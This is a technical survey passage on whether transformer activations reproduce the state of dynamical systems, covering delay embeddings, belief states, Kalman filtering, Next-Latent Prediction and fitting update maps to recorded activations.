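Two masses joined by springs have a state of four numbers, two positions and two velocities. When Duthé and colleagues gave the transformer only the first mass's position, it failed with a window of three measurements but recovered both natural frequencies with a window of four. When they gave it both masses' positions, three time steps were enough.

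Because this system is linear, each past measurement gives one linear equation for the present state. The state has four unknowns, so three measurements are too few, but four are enough if their equations are independent. Takens' theorem would give nine. The attention weights switched rapidly between positions with three measurements and formed a more regular pattern with four.

A single head can handle this case because none of the exact coefficients is appreciably positive. If the sampling rate was again 25 per second, the stated masses and springs give coefficients of about −0.07, 0.00, −0.13 and −0.94, from newest to oldest. One head with a negative output weight can come close to all four.

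### Equal positions with different phases

The nonlinear Van der Pol oscillator settles from almost any starting point into the same closed loop in the plane of position and velocity, called its limit cycle. Duthé and colleagues trained models on short trajectories from 1,500 starting states and tested them on a long trajectory near the limit cycle. With position and velocity as inputs, an ordinary feed-forward network did about as well as a transformer, as expected when a single observation is a full state.

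The results were very different when the models received only the position. The transformers read five positions, and the feed-forward network read one:

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.025 |
| Transformer, one latent coordinate, no position encoding | 0.0018 |
| Transformer, two latent coordinates, no position encoding | 0.0018 |
| Transformer, one latent coordinate, position encoding | 0.00058 |
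| Transformer, two latent coordinates, position encoding | 0.00002 |

The latent coordinates are the components of the newest token's vector after attention, the only vector that the output layers receive. It is the sum of the token's own embedding and the result of attention. Without position encoding, it has the form

h = x(t)·w + s(t)·w′,

where w and w′ are fixed vectors and s(t) is the weighted average of the positions in the window. In the trained models without position encoding, the weights were almost equal.

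An average ignores order, but this sum can still reconstruct a velocity because it also includes the newest position separately. For the frictionless spring with six samples per swing, the plain average of the last five positions is −0.1q − 0.17v. Together with q, this average determines v, so the pair of x(t) and s(t) is a smooth copy of the state. Lengthening the window to six positions makes the average always zero, so the activation no longer determines v, even though the window contains more information.

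Duthé and colleagues plotted the one-coordinate latent value h against position x and found that equal positions at different phases have different latent values. The pair (x, h) therefore separates the phases, but the output layers receive only h. A continuous function that assigns one number to each point of a closed loop must take some values at least twice, so h alone cannot determine the state on the limit cycle. Predicting the next position requires only that position, which is a single number. The model with one coordinate and position encoding can therefore have an error more than 40 times lower than the feed-forward network's even though h does not determine the full state. With two coordinates, the latent vectors traced a closed loop, as a copy of the limit cycle should.

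Alcalde and colleagues reverse the order of the two operations, so their network applies a nonlinear function to each past observation and then averages the results by attention. The network matched linear delay models on nearly linear systems and did considerably better on strongly nonlinear and chaotic ones.

### Too few latent dimensions

The Chafee-Infante equation describes a quantity u that varies along a line and changes through reaction and diffusion. A full description of u needs infinitely many numbers, but with the parameters Duthé and colleagues chose, its long-term behaviour takes place on a two-dimensional surface. The transformer received five successive values of u at a single point, which meets Takens' threshold of 2 × 2 + 1.

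With two latent coordinates, the latent vectors collapsed into a narrow, thickened curve. The errors varied widely across ten training runs, and some models did worse than a feed-forward network that read only the latest value. Models with three latent coordinates had the lowest errors, and their latent vectors spread out into a surface that matched the main components of u. Duthé and colleagues conclude that the network needs a third dimension to unfold the window before the output layers reduce it to two.

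Extra latent dimensions are sometimes unavoidable. A closed loop is one-dimensional but doesn't fit into a line without overlapping itself, and a sphere doesn't fit into a plane. But two components of u are enough to identify each point on the Chafee-Infante surface, so a function of the window could, in principle, represent the surface with two coordinates.

For the models without position encoding, the advantage of three coordinates over two must come from easier training, because both kinds of model can compute exactly the same predictions. According to the published equations, their latent vector is x(t)·w + s(t)·w′ in this case too, so it stays in a plane however many coordinates it has. The attention weights also depend on the window in the same way for two coordinates as for three. With position encoding, the vector gains further terms, and a third coordinate can add capacity.

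A narrow shape also does not prove that states overlap. If w and w′ point in nearly the same direction, the latent vectors look like a thick curve even when each state has its own vector. This squeezing does not affect conjugacy, but it makes states harder to distinguish when there is noise or limited numerical precision. The large errors in some runs suggest that information was lost in those runs, but a plot alone cannot confirm this.

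### Folding by symmetry

In Duthé and colleagues' plot of two successive measurements of the Chafee-Infante equation, well-separated states fall almost on top of each other. This more likely comes from using two measurements where the theorem requires five than from the equation's symmetry, which they also suggest makes the surface harder to unfold. If u solves the equation, so does −u, but reversing the sign of u also reverses the sign of every measurement. The windows of u and −u are therefore opposite and coincide only if all the measurements are zero. *Physics-informed reduced-order modelling with equivariant spectral submanifolds* (2026) proves the general rule that if a symmetry transforms the measurements in a consistent way, it transforms the windows in the same way. *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis* (2020) likewise notes that a single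 variable is enough to recover an inversion symmetry.

When a symmetry of the system leaves the measurement unchanged, the reconstructed copy of the state space merges the states that the symmetry relates. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, has three variables x, y and z, and its equations stay the same when x and y both change sign. Two states that differ only in those signs therefore produce the same recording of z. *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) confirms this numerically, reporting a value of only 0.048 for a statistic that measures how continuously the full Lorenz state depends on windows of z. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) extends the point to measurements that are unchanged by translations, rotations or reflections. For instance, a recording of a planet's distance from the Sun is the same for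 an orbit and its mirror image, so it cannot be used to tell whether the planet moves clockwise.

This kind of folding is less harmful to the dynamics than the overlap at the spring's turning points. If a network receives the square of the spring's position, the states (q, v) and (−q, −v) produce the same windows, and so do their successors, which also differ only in sign. A step map on the merged states therefore exists, and predictions can be perfect. Starting from (1, 0), the squared positions are 1, ¼, ¼, 1 and repeat every three steps, while the spring's state repeats every six. The spring is semiconjugate to the folded system but not conjugate to it.

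### A hidden parameter

A network can also merge states that its input window distinguishes. In their last experiment, Duthé and colleagues used simulations of fluid flowing past a cylinder, which sheds vortices in a regular cycle. The details of the cycle depend on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous effects. The input to their transformer was a short history of one velocity component at one point, for flows with many Reynolds numbers.

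The Reynolds number is constant during each run, but the future depends on it, so it belongs to the state. A model that did not receive it still predicted the next measurement well, with a mean absolute error of at most about 0.023 at every tested Reynolds number, but the loops for different Reynolds numbers overlapped heavily in its latent space. A model that received the Reynolds number as an input kept the loops apart.

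Duthé and colleagues then reconstructed the velocity throughout the fluid from each model's latent vectors. The average error was 0.00745 without the Reynolds number and 0.00011 with it, almost 70 times smaller. The model without the Reynolds number was trained only to predict the next measurement, so training did little to make it preserve a parameter that barely affects a single step. The difference could matter a great deal over many steps in free-running mode.

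### Embeddings before and after training

In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) studied how good these copies are and when they appear. They trained one-layer transformers and linear recurrent units (a type of linear state-space model) to predict the next x of the Lorenz system from noisy values of x. During training, they measured how well decoders recovered y and z from the layer's output. They also compared each point's 20 nearest neighbours in the true state space with its 20 nearest in the network, and estimated how much the future still varied among points with similar outputs.

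Before training, the recurrent units scored much higher than the transformers on all these measures. The transformers gradually approached them during training. The recurrent units also predicted slightly better after training. Across networks, better prediction correlated with better nonlinear decoding (0.76), better linear decoding (0.56) and greater overlap of neighbours (0.64).

In a pair of example networks, however, the recurrent unit's output had an effective dimension of 1.29, compared with 2.47 for the transformer and about 2 for the Lorenz attractor. Adding noise to the data also increased the recurrent units' errors by a larger percentage than the transformers'. Ostrow and colleagues attribute this to excessive folding. Their measures can detect when a network's copy of the attractor loses variables or separates neighbouring points, but none tests whether the copy has a smooth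 inverse.

A theorem by Grigoryeva and colleagues helps explain the recurrent units' head start. Consider a linear recurrence

u(t) = A·u(t−1) + C·y(t)

whose matrix A shrinks old contributions fast enough. Its hidden vector is a weighted sum of all past measurements, C·y(t) + A·C·y(t−1) + A²·C·y(t−2) and so on. If u has at least 2d + 1 components and A and C are random, the hidden vector is almost surely an embedding of the physical state for generic measurements. Takens' delay map is the special case in which A merely moves each stored measurement down by one place. An untrained recurrent unit can therefore contain a full copy of a system about which it has learned nothing.

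An untrained transformer has no such guarantee. With small random weights, its attention is nearly uniform, so its output is close to an unweighted average of all the measurements so far. Late in a long sequence, this average barely changes between steps, which probably explains why the transformers start poorly.

*Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers* (Hart, 2025) extends the result to nonlinear recurrent networks. If the hidden vector settles into a function of the physical state and has more than 2d components, this function is generically an embedding. Hart also proves that for some recurrent networks the embedding preserves distances and angles exactly.

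Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, consider several successive hidden vectors together. Their network follows h(t+1) = W·h(t) + y(t) + b. Rearranging gives y(t) = h(t+1) − W·h(t) − b, so two successive hidden vectors determine the measurement between them, whatever W is. They prove that if W shrinks every vector, the factor by which this translation amplifies errors stays bounded however many hidden vectors one stacks. They also stress that the measurements must already form an embedding. For example, no recurrence can recover the spring's velocity from positions taken every half swing.

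These theorems rely on a fixed update rule, whereas a transformer's attention weights change with its input. This flexibility appeared to be useful in experiments by Bao and colleagues. They trained two-layer transformers on one three-variable system and tested them on the Lorenz-96 system, whose number of variables can be chosen freely. For each version of Lorenz-96, they determined how many past values a simple statistical model needs to best match the transformer's predictions. This number grew linearly with the dimension of the attractor, although the transformers received only one variable and were not given the dimension. A measure of the number of independent patterns in the transformers' attention also grew linearly.

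This is good evidence that the transformers adapt the length of their effective window to the system, in line with Takens' theorem. But both measures are averages over many contexts, and a network can use enough measurements to determine the state without storing the state in any one activation. Showing that an activation is a copy of the physical state requires checking whether different states ever produce the same activation.

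## States defined by what they predict, and training a transformer to carry them

Comparing activations with a physical state requires first choosing the variables that make up that state. An alternative is to define the state from the observations alone, by treating two histories as the same whenever they lead to the same future. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) lists several versions of this idea, including the predictive state representations of reinforcement learning, which define a state by what it predicts, without postulating a hidden variable.

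### Histories with the same future

Two histories are **predictively equivalent** if each continuation has the same probability after both. For the frictionless spring with six samples per swing, the histories (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 1, 0), oldest first, are equivalent because both continue with −1, −1, 0. Any two histories of the spring that end in the same two positions are equivalent, so the equivalence classes form a plane, as pairs of position and velocity do.

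These classes have an update rule, since the next class depends only on the current class and the next observation y. If two equivalent histories are both followed by y, the longer histories are also equivalent, because every continuation that begins with y had the same probability after both original histories. If the future is deterministic, the current class also determines y, and the update rule becomes a step map from each class to the next.

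A **belief state** is a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. The context window is a sufficient summary for a model that recomputes it at every step, but it usually contains much that makes no difference to the future. A sufficient summary is **minimal** if one can compute it from every other sufficient summary. The equivalence classes are minimal because any summary that merged two histories with different futures would predict at least one of them wrongly.

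The minimal state needed to predict the physical system's future can differ from the one needed to predict the transformer's future outputs. The three exact predictors of the spring illustrate this. The forgetting predictor uses only the last two positions, so its minimal state has two numbers for any window. The contracting and expanding predictors also give weight to the oldest of the four positions, and their next four predictions determine the entire window. Their minimal state therefore has four numbers on the full window space, although two are enough on true trajectories.

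The exact definition is also fragile. If the contracting predictor added only a ten-thousandth of the defect, its minimal state would still have four numbers, two of which would hardly affect its predictions. Anyone applying the definition to a trained network has to choose how large a difference in predictions to ignore.

### Minimal linear systems

For linear systems, a classical theorem of control theory settles how far two minimal states can differ. Consider a system with state s, input u and output y:

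s(t+1) = A·s(t) + B·u(t), y(t) = C·s(t).

Many choices of the matrices A, B and C give the same response to every input when the system starts at rest. Each choice is a realization of that response. The theorem says that any two realizations of the smallest possible dimension differ only by an invertible matrix T:

A′ = TAT⁻¹, B′ = TB, C′ = CT⁻¹.

The reason is easiest to see for two linear systems that have no inputs and can produce exactly the same output sequences. If different states within each system always produce different sequences, each state of one system can be paired with the one state of the other that produces the same sequence. This pairing is linear, because adding two states adds their sequences. One time step removes the first entry from both sequences, so paired states remain paired. Writing the pairing as a matrix T gives the conjugacy equation, TA = A′T. For the spring,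 the map from position and velocity to the last two positions is such a T.

This theorem would make the question of whether a transformer and a physical system are the same well-posed. If a researcher could reduce both to minimal linear states, equal behaviour would guarantee a conjugacy between the reduced systems, whatever the sizes of the original state spaces. This is stricter than standard conjugacy because T has to match the outputs as well as the steps, and because T is linear and so preserves eigenvalues.

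For nonlinear systems, two minimal summaries still always determine each other, so a one-to-one translation exists, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the translation is continuous. For example, one summary of the spring might store its velocity v, and another might store v + 1 when v is zero or positive and v otherwise. Both are minimal, but the translation between them jumps at v = 0, so it is not a conjugacy.

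### An oscillator of unknown frequency

A transformer trained on a single spring can store the frequency in its weights. If the training data include oscillators of many frequencies, the frequency becomes part of the state, as the Reynolds number does in the fluid simulations.

Let θ be the angle through which the oscillator turns between samples. Its positions satisfy x(t) + x(t−2) = 2cos θ · x(t−1), so three positions reveal

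2cos θ = (x(t) + x(t−2)) / x(t−1).

Writing w for 2cos θ, a complete state is (x(t), x(t−1), w), with the step map

(a, b, w) → (wa − b, a, w).

The state now has three numbers instead of two. The step map is no longer linear, because it multiplies two components of the state, even though each oscillator is linear. Since w never changes, the state space consists of separate slices, one for each value of w, and only one slice can be conjugate to a given spring. Also, w doesn't always identify the physical frequency. Turning by 60 degrees per sample gives the same w as turning by 300, and later positions can't distinguish the two.

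The formula fails when x(t−1) = 0. For example, the positions −1, 0 and 1 fit every frequency, so the next position could be anything between −2 and 2. When x(t−1) is close to 0, small errors have large effects. At x(t−1) = 0.05, an error of 0.01 in x(t) changes the estimate of w by 0.2, which can change the estimated angle from 60 degrees to about 53.

A fourth position removes the problem. Unless the oscillator is at rest, x(t−1) and x(t−2) cannot both be zero, so one can combine the two available estimates:

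w = [x(t−1)(x(t) + x(t−2)) + x(t−2)(x(t−1) + x(t−3))] / [x(t−1)² + x(t−2)²].

No number of measurements reveals the frequency of an oscillator at rest. All such oscillators have the same future whatever their frequency, so they share one predictive state. A network that receives the frequency as a separate input may still represent them differently, and its activations then contain more than the minimal state.

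### Noise and the Kalman filter

If the measurements are noisy, no finite window of them determines the physical state exactly. The past measurements then give a probability distribution over physical states, and this distribution serves as the state instead.

For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the distribution is also Gaussian, so its mean and covariance describe it completely. The Kalman filter computes both recursively. Suppose that the hidden state follows s(t+1) = F·s(t) plus noise of covariance Q, and that the instrument records y(t) = H·s(t) plus noise of covariance R. The filter first moves the old mean m and covariance P forward in time:

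m⁻ = Fm, P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q.

It then corrects them with the new measurement:

K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹, m = m⁻ + K(y − Hm⁻), P = (I − KH)P⁻.

The gain K determines how much weight the new measurement gets. For the spring, the mean has two components and the covariance has three, so the belief state has five numbers instead of two. The covariance doesn't depend on the measured values. If random disturbances affect the motion, the covariance settles to a constant, after which only the mean varies. If only the measurements are noisy, the covariance keeps shrinking as data accumulate, so the belief state never returns to an earlier value even when the spring does.

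The mean behaves differently in driven and free-running mode. When the filter receives its own prediction Hm⁻ in place of y, the correction is zero and the mean follows F exactly, like a noiseless copy of the physical system. In driven mode, the mean follows

m(t) = (I − KH)F·m(t−1) + K·y(t).

In driven mode, the coefficient of m(t−1) is (I − KH)F. Its eigenvalues describe how quickly the filter forgets its old estimates, while the eigenvalues of F describe the spring. Reading the dynamics off this coefficient would therefore give the wrong oscillator, even if the filter were perfect.

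Forgetting also determines how long a window has to be. Akman and colleagues derive their exponential bound from filter stability, which means that filters with different starting beliefs converge when they receive the same measurements. Cutting off the history amounts to restarting the filter from a fixed and probably wrong belief. They construct a transformer that runs this truncated filter on M observations with M + 1 layers and one head per layer. A filter for a frictionless spring without disturbances does not forget in this way. The best linear prediction from the spring's last M noisy positions has an error variance of 2σ²/M when M is a multiple of six, where σ² is the noise variance of each position.

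Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, tested whether transformers learn to predict like a Kalman filter. They generated a new random linear system with an eight-component hidden state for every training example, so the network could not memorize one set of dynamics. The context contained up to 40 measurements, along with the transition matrix F, the noise levels and the vectors relating each measurement to the state. As the context grew, the predictions of a 32-layer transformer approached those of the Kalman filter and moved away from those of regression methods that ignore the dynamics. Withholding the noise levels made little difference.

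Withholding F as well made the task much harder. When the state had eight components, the transformer's predictions most resembled those of stochastic gradient descent, one of the simple regression methods. With two components, they approached those of a Kalman filter that was given F. An eight-by-eight matrix has 64 entries and a two-by-two matrix has four, so the combined state that the network must infer is far larger with eight components. Akram and Vikalo also simulated a moving target with an unknown turn rate. Conventional filters handle this by adding the turn rate to the state vector, just as the oscillator's state includes its frequency. The transformer had to infer the turn rate from the context, and it predicted better than these filters.

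Most of this evidence concerns outputs. A network can reproduce a Kalman filter's predictions by computing a weighted sum over the whole context, without storing a mean and covariance in any one activation. Akram and Vikalo prove that operations available to a transformer can implement the filter's recursion, but they do not show that training finds this implementation. They also trained a transformer to output the hidden state directly, with similar success, but they gave it the states as training targets.

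### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside the network. They used hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. Let η be the row of probabilities that an observer assigns to the hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of joint probabilities of emitting token x and moving from one hidden state to another. After token x, Bayes' rule gives

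η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing considers the three places in the pattern equally likely. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows the random bit comes next. After 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In all three situations, the probability that the next token is 0 is ½, but the probability that the token after it is 0 is ½, 1 and ¼ respectively. The situations are therefore different belief states, but predicting only the next token cannot distinguish them.

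The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its belief states are points in a triangle, and the set of all reachable points is a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with a width of 64 and a context of ten tokens, to predict the next token. They then fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the final layer's activations to the correct belief states, and the fractal appeared in the fitted points.

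The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A map fitted to 20 percent of the sequences also worked on the other 80 percent. Shuffling the belief states among the sequences made the fitted points collapse to the centre of the triangle. These checks make overfitting an unlikely explanation. But in Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief state linearly, so any network that predicts the next token well will contain the fractal in some form.

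The RRXOR process is a more demanding test. It emits two random bits, then a bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which share their next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retained information beyond what it needed to predict the next token.

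This result held only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. No single layer, including the final one, represented the 36 states well. A linear probe of one layer can therefore miss a state that the network does represent. A transformer can also solve RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, and Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-chosen weights that does so.

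They did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated this for Mess3 with a one-layer transformer. Bayes' rule is recursive, but an attention layer processes all tokens in parallel. They found that attention starts from the long-run distribution π of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token z_s in the context:

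π + Σ_s [P(present hidden state | z_s) − π].

In one trained network, the attention weight on a token shrank by a factor of 0.55 with each further step into the past, as the theory predicts for that process. The feed-forward layer then brought the resulting approximate belief close to the exact one.

The network thus computes each belief afresh from the context instead of updating the previous one. To the extent that the beliefs are accurate, their sequence still follows Bayes' rule, but no part of the network applies that rule from one token to the next. The method also cannot work unchanged on RRXOR, where no single earlier token contains information about the current hidden state and only combinations of tokens do.

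Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the search for belief states to six open language models that had not been trained on such processes. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, selected partly because the language models could predict them well. Each language model had to infer the process while tracking its hidden state, much like a network given an oscillator of unknown frequency. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes were more accurate than the true next-token probabilities would allow.

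Probes also scored surprisingly well in most families on control sequences with only short-range dependence, so part of a high score comes from generic structure in the activations. Balcells and colleagues therefore replaced the belief component of the activations at the last ten tokens with that of another belief state, and the model's output shifted towards the prediction that the inserted belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is causal evidence that the belief component affects the next-token prediction, but a belief state also contains the next-token probabilities, which alone could explain the shift. It remains unresolved whether the rest of the inserted belief affects later tokens, as it would have to if the state governed the network's dynamics.

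### Why next-token training is not enough

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect next-token prediction does not force a token's final vector to be a belief state. Suppose the training data contain only the sequences ACA and BCB, equally often. The second letter is always C, so a network can give A and B the same final vector and still predict it perfectly. But that vector is not a belief state, because the third letter depends on the first. The network can still predict the third letter, because attention can retrieve the first letter from the cache one step later.

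A recurrent network with only a hidden vector cannot recover information that the vector has lost. For transformers, Shai and colleagues proposed that all the information about the future must be present somewhere across the layers at each token. Their experiments fit this proposal, but it is not logically necessary. If the only sequences are ACDA and BCDB, the letter after C is always D, so the vectors at C don't need to encode the first letter. Attention can retrieve it at D, where it is needed to predict the last letter. In this example the cache is a state, but the vectors at C are not, even with all layers joined together.

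The same can happen with a spring, because the final vector only has to determine the next position, as in the one-coordinate models of the Van der Pol oscillator. A conjugacy test on final vectors could therefore fail even if the network predicts perfectly.

Predicting several future tokens separately does not always help. Hu and colleagues give the example of four equally frequent sequences, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. After either D or S, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B. But the two letters match after D and differ after S, and separate predictions cannot express this.

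Deterministic trajectories avoid this difficulty because each future position has only one possible value. For a spring of known frequency, a final vector that yields the next two positions exactly determines the whole future. If the frequency is unknown, four positions are enough. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) state the general condition in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A process is k-observable if the joint distribution of the next k tokens determines the distribution of everything after them. For such a process, a network that correctly predicts this joint distribution from its final vector has a belief state in that vector, but k may be very large.

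Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to add a second transformer that reads the sequence backwards from its end. The combined model learns to predict both the token after a given beginning and the token before a given ending. The forward vector alone is then enough to generate the rest of the sequence in reverse, starting with the last token, so this vector must be a belief state. Training takes a lot of compute because it uses all pairs of beginnings and endings. Teoh and colleagues found that even with only a tenth of the pairs, the method completed 0.89 training steps per second, against 3.09 for an ordinary transformer.

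### Next-Latent Prediction

Teoh and colleagues' cheaper method, Next-Latent Prediction, trains the transformer together with a small companion network. The companion receives the transformer's final vector h_t and the next token x_{t+1}, and predicts the transformer's next final vector. Ideal training satisfies two conditions:

1. Next-token consistency: h_t gives the correct probabilities for x_{t+1}.
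2. Transition consistency: h_t and x_{t+1} together determine h_{t+1}, and the companion computes it correctly.

Neither condition is enough alone. A vector that never changes has perfectly predictable transitions but carries no information. In Hu and colleagues' example, the network that merges A and B predicts every token correctly but violates transition consistency, because it has the same vector after A as after B but must produce different vectors after AC and BC.

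Backward induction from the end of the sequence proves that the two conditions together are sufficient. The vector before the last token is a belief state because only one token remains, and next-token consistency ensures that the vector predicts that token's distribution. Now suppose that h_{k+1} is a belief state. From h_k, the output layer gives the probabilities of the next token, and for each possible token the companion gives h_{k+1}, which predicts everything that follows. So h_k predicts the whole future and is also a belief state.

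In practice, training minimizes a sum of three terms:

loss = next-token error + λ₁·D(h_{t+1}, ĥ_{t+1}) + λ₂·KL(p(·|h_{t+1}) ‖ p(·|ĥ_{t+1})).

Here ĥ_{t+1} is the companion's prediction of h_{t+1}. D is a distance that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the token probabilities computed from ĥ_{t+1} are from those computed from h_{t+1}. The D term treats h_{t+1} as a fixed target, so its gradient changes the companion and the earlier vector h_t. This trains the transformer to put information in h_t that helps the companion predict h_{t+1}. The companion can also predict several steps ahead if it is applied repeatedly with the true tokens as input, though the proof requires only one step.

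The two conditions guarantee that h_t is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. Suppose a network's final vector for the spring contains the last two positions and the step number. It satisfies both conditions, since the companion can update the step number by adding one. But the step number never repeats, so the vector's dynamics have no periodic orbits and are not conjugate to the spring's. Any pressure towards a smaller state has to come from elsewhere, such as the companion's limited capacity or a shorter context.

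Teoh and colleagues measured compactness on taxi routes through Manhattan, a benchmark that Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2024. These are street routes, not physical trajectories. The tokens are turns, the state is an intersection together with a destination, and the map has 4,580 intersections. The models trained on random routes, and the three alternatives to ordinary training looked eight steps beyond the next token:

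| Training method | Valid new routes | Sequence compression | Effective rank | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Several tokens, separately | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Several tokens, jointly | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87.0% |
| Next-Latent Prediction | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

Sequence compression is the most direct test of predictive equivalence. It measures how often a model gives identical continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect model would score 1. Effective rank uses the singular values of the final vectors to estimate how many directions they spread along. In the detour test, a random legal turn replaces the model's preferred turn 75 percent of the time.

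Next-Latent Prediction has the best or joint best result in every column. But predicting several tokens separately gave the same detour score and nearly the same rank, so much of the gain over ordinary training may come from predicting further ahead. Its clearest advantage over that method is in compression, where the model still treated equivalent histories differently in 29 percent of cases. Effective rank can also differ from the number of state variables, because a curved two-dimensional surface can spread along many directions. All four models made only legal turns on the standard next-token test, so that test could not distinguish them.

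For a conjugacy test, the companion network is the most useful product of this training. Let C be the companion and let x(h) be the most probable next token according to the output layer. Then

g(h) = C(h, x(h))

is a step map on vectors of fixed size, which an ordinary transformer lacks.

However, this map describes the companion's computation, and it matches the transformer's only as closely as training has made the two agree. Language models with 1.3 billion weights give one indication of this agreement. The companion drafted several tokens at a time, and the transformer checked them. With training on two-step predictions, the transformer accepted an average of 2.8 to 4.9 drafted tokens per round, depending on the kind of text.

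The transformer and its companion can also diverge on sequences longer than those used in training. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 tokens to track the combined effect of successive rearrangements of five objects. The transformer failed on longer sequences. The companion, which received only its first vector from the transformer and then ran by itself on the incoming tokens, was still more than 95 percent accurate at 36 tokens. Testing g would have found the correct dynamics, but they were the companion's, not the transformer's. For a transformer already trained without a companion, a researcher has to fit an update map to recorded activations, and the same question arises of whether the map agrees with the transformer.

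## Fitting an update map to activations

An **update map** U takes the present activation z(t) and the next observation y(t+1) and returns the next activation:

z(t+1) ≈ U(z(t), y(t+1)).

A recurrent network has an update rule of this form, but a transformer does not, so a U fitted to recorded activations is a researcher's external description of the network.

### What the next token reads

Let h_ℓ(t) be the vector of token t after layer ℓ, with h₀(t) for the token's embedding. Layer ℓ computes h_ℓ(t+1) from the layer ℓ − 1 vectors of tokens up to t+1. It does not use h_ℓ(t), which is available only to the layers above ℓ. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, described this as a limitation because the lower layers cannot use the higher-layer vectors of earlier tokens when processing later ones, even though those vectors have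 already been computed.

In free-running mode, a deep layer can affect a shallow layer at a later step only through the decoded token, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and a choice among the planetary model's 7,000 bins carries at most about 13.

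In driven mode, fitting a map from h_ℓ(t) to h_ℓ(t+1) also fails to define an internal flow. If a researcher overwrites h_ℓ(t) with random numbers and keeps the observations fixed, h_ℓ(t+1) does not change. The fitted map may still predict h_ℓ(t+1) very accurately, because the network computes both vectors from nearly the same observations. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) accordingly writes each hidden vector as a function of the tokens in the context window, without using the previous hidden vector.

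The network that merely copies the spring's last two positions is again an example. If it copies them into its first-layer vector, (x(t), x(t−1)), that vector follows the spring's map in driven mode. But at the next token the network gets x(t) from the embedding of token t and doesn't use the earlier vector. The fitted map therefore predicts each vector correctly from the one before, which is all conjugacy requires, but it wrongly predicts that changing one vector would change the next.

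Some newer designs do have a recurrent step. Fan and colleagues' Feedback Transformer lets the lowest layer at each token read the highest-level vectors of earlier tokens. Tirosh and colleagues feed a shortened version of the predicted distribution back in along with the next token. They tested two-layer models on tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, with up to 16 rearrangements in training. An ordinary transformer solved only sequences of up to 6 rearrangements, even with eight times the training. The feedback version, trained on the states of a recurrent teacher, was 96 percent accurate on sequences of 32. But these models still keep a cache, so the fed-back vector alone is not their full state.

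### Which activations to follow

A researcher can follow the last token at one layer, the last token at all layers, or all tokens at one layer. The sizes below are for the 12-layer planetary transformer, whose context holds 999 rows.

| Activations | Numbers | Enough to compute the next token's? | Enough to compute the next layer's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, one layer | 768 | Not in general | Not in general |
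| Last token, all layers | 9,216 | Not in general | Does not apply |
| All tokens, one layer | 767,232 | If they determine the observations | Yes |

Attention at the next token uses all earlier tokens, so the last token's vectors are enough for an update map only if they contain everything from the past that the network will still use. Vectors for all tokens at one layer avoid this problem as long as each identifies its own observation, because together they determine the context window. But together they are about a thousand times larger than a single vector.

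Most researchers therefore follow the last token at one layer, and the choice of layer matters. In an ordinary transformer, each vector both stores context for later tokens and predicts the next one. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, studied language models that use separate streams for storage and prediction. The storage stream kept information about the previous token through its final layer, while the prediction stream lost it in the later layers. A transformer trained on orbits may likewise discard the velocity once it has computed the next position. If so, a middle layer is a better place to look for a state than the last one.

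### Layers as time

Either token position or layer depth can serve as time. Jaca and colleagues call the sequence of vectors at one layer, token after token, a horizontal trajectory, and the path of one token through the layers a vertical trajectory. Researchers have studied vertical trajectories more, partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, much as a numerical integrator adds a small change at every time step. The studies below all used language models.

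Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed the last token's activation vector through the 64 half-layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Most components of the vector stayed highly correlated from one half-layer to the next, and the vector moved faster in the later layers. They also moved the vector to arbitrary points on a plane at various depths. It tended to come back towards its usual path after a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far away after a move at the first or last layer.

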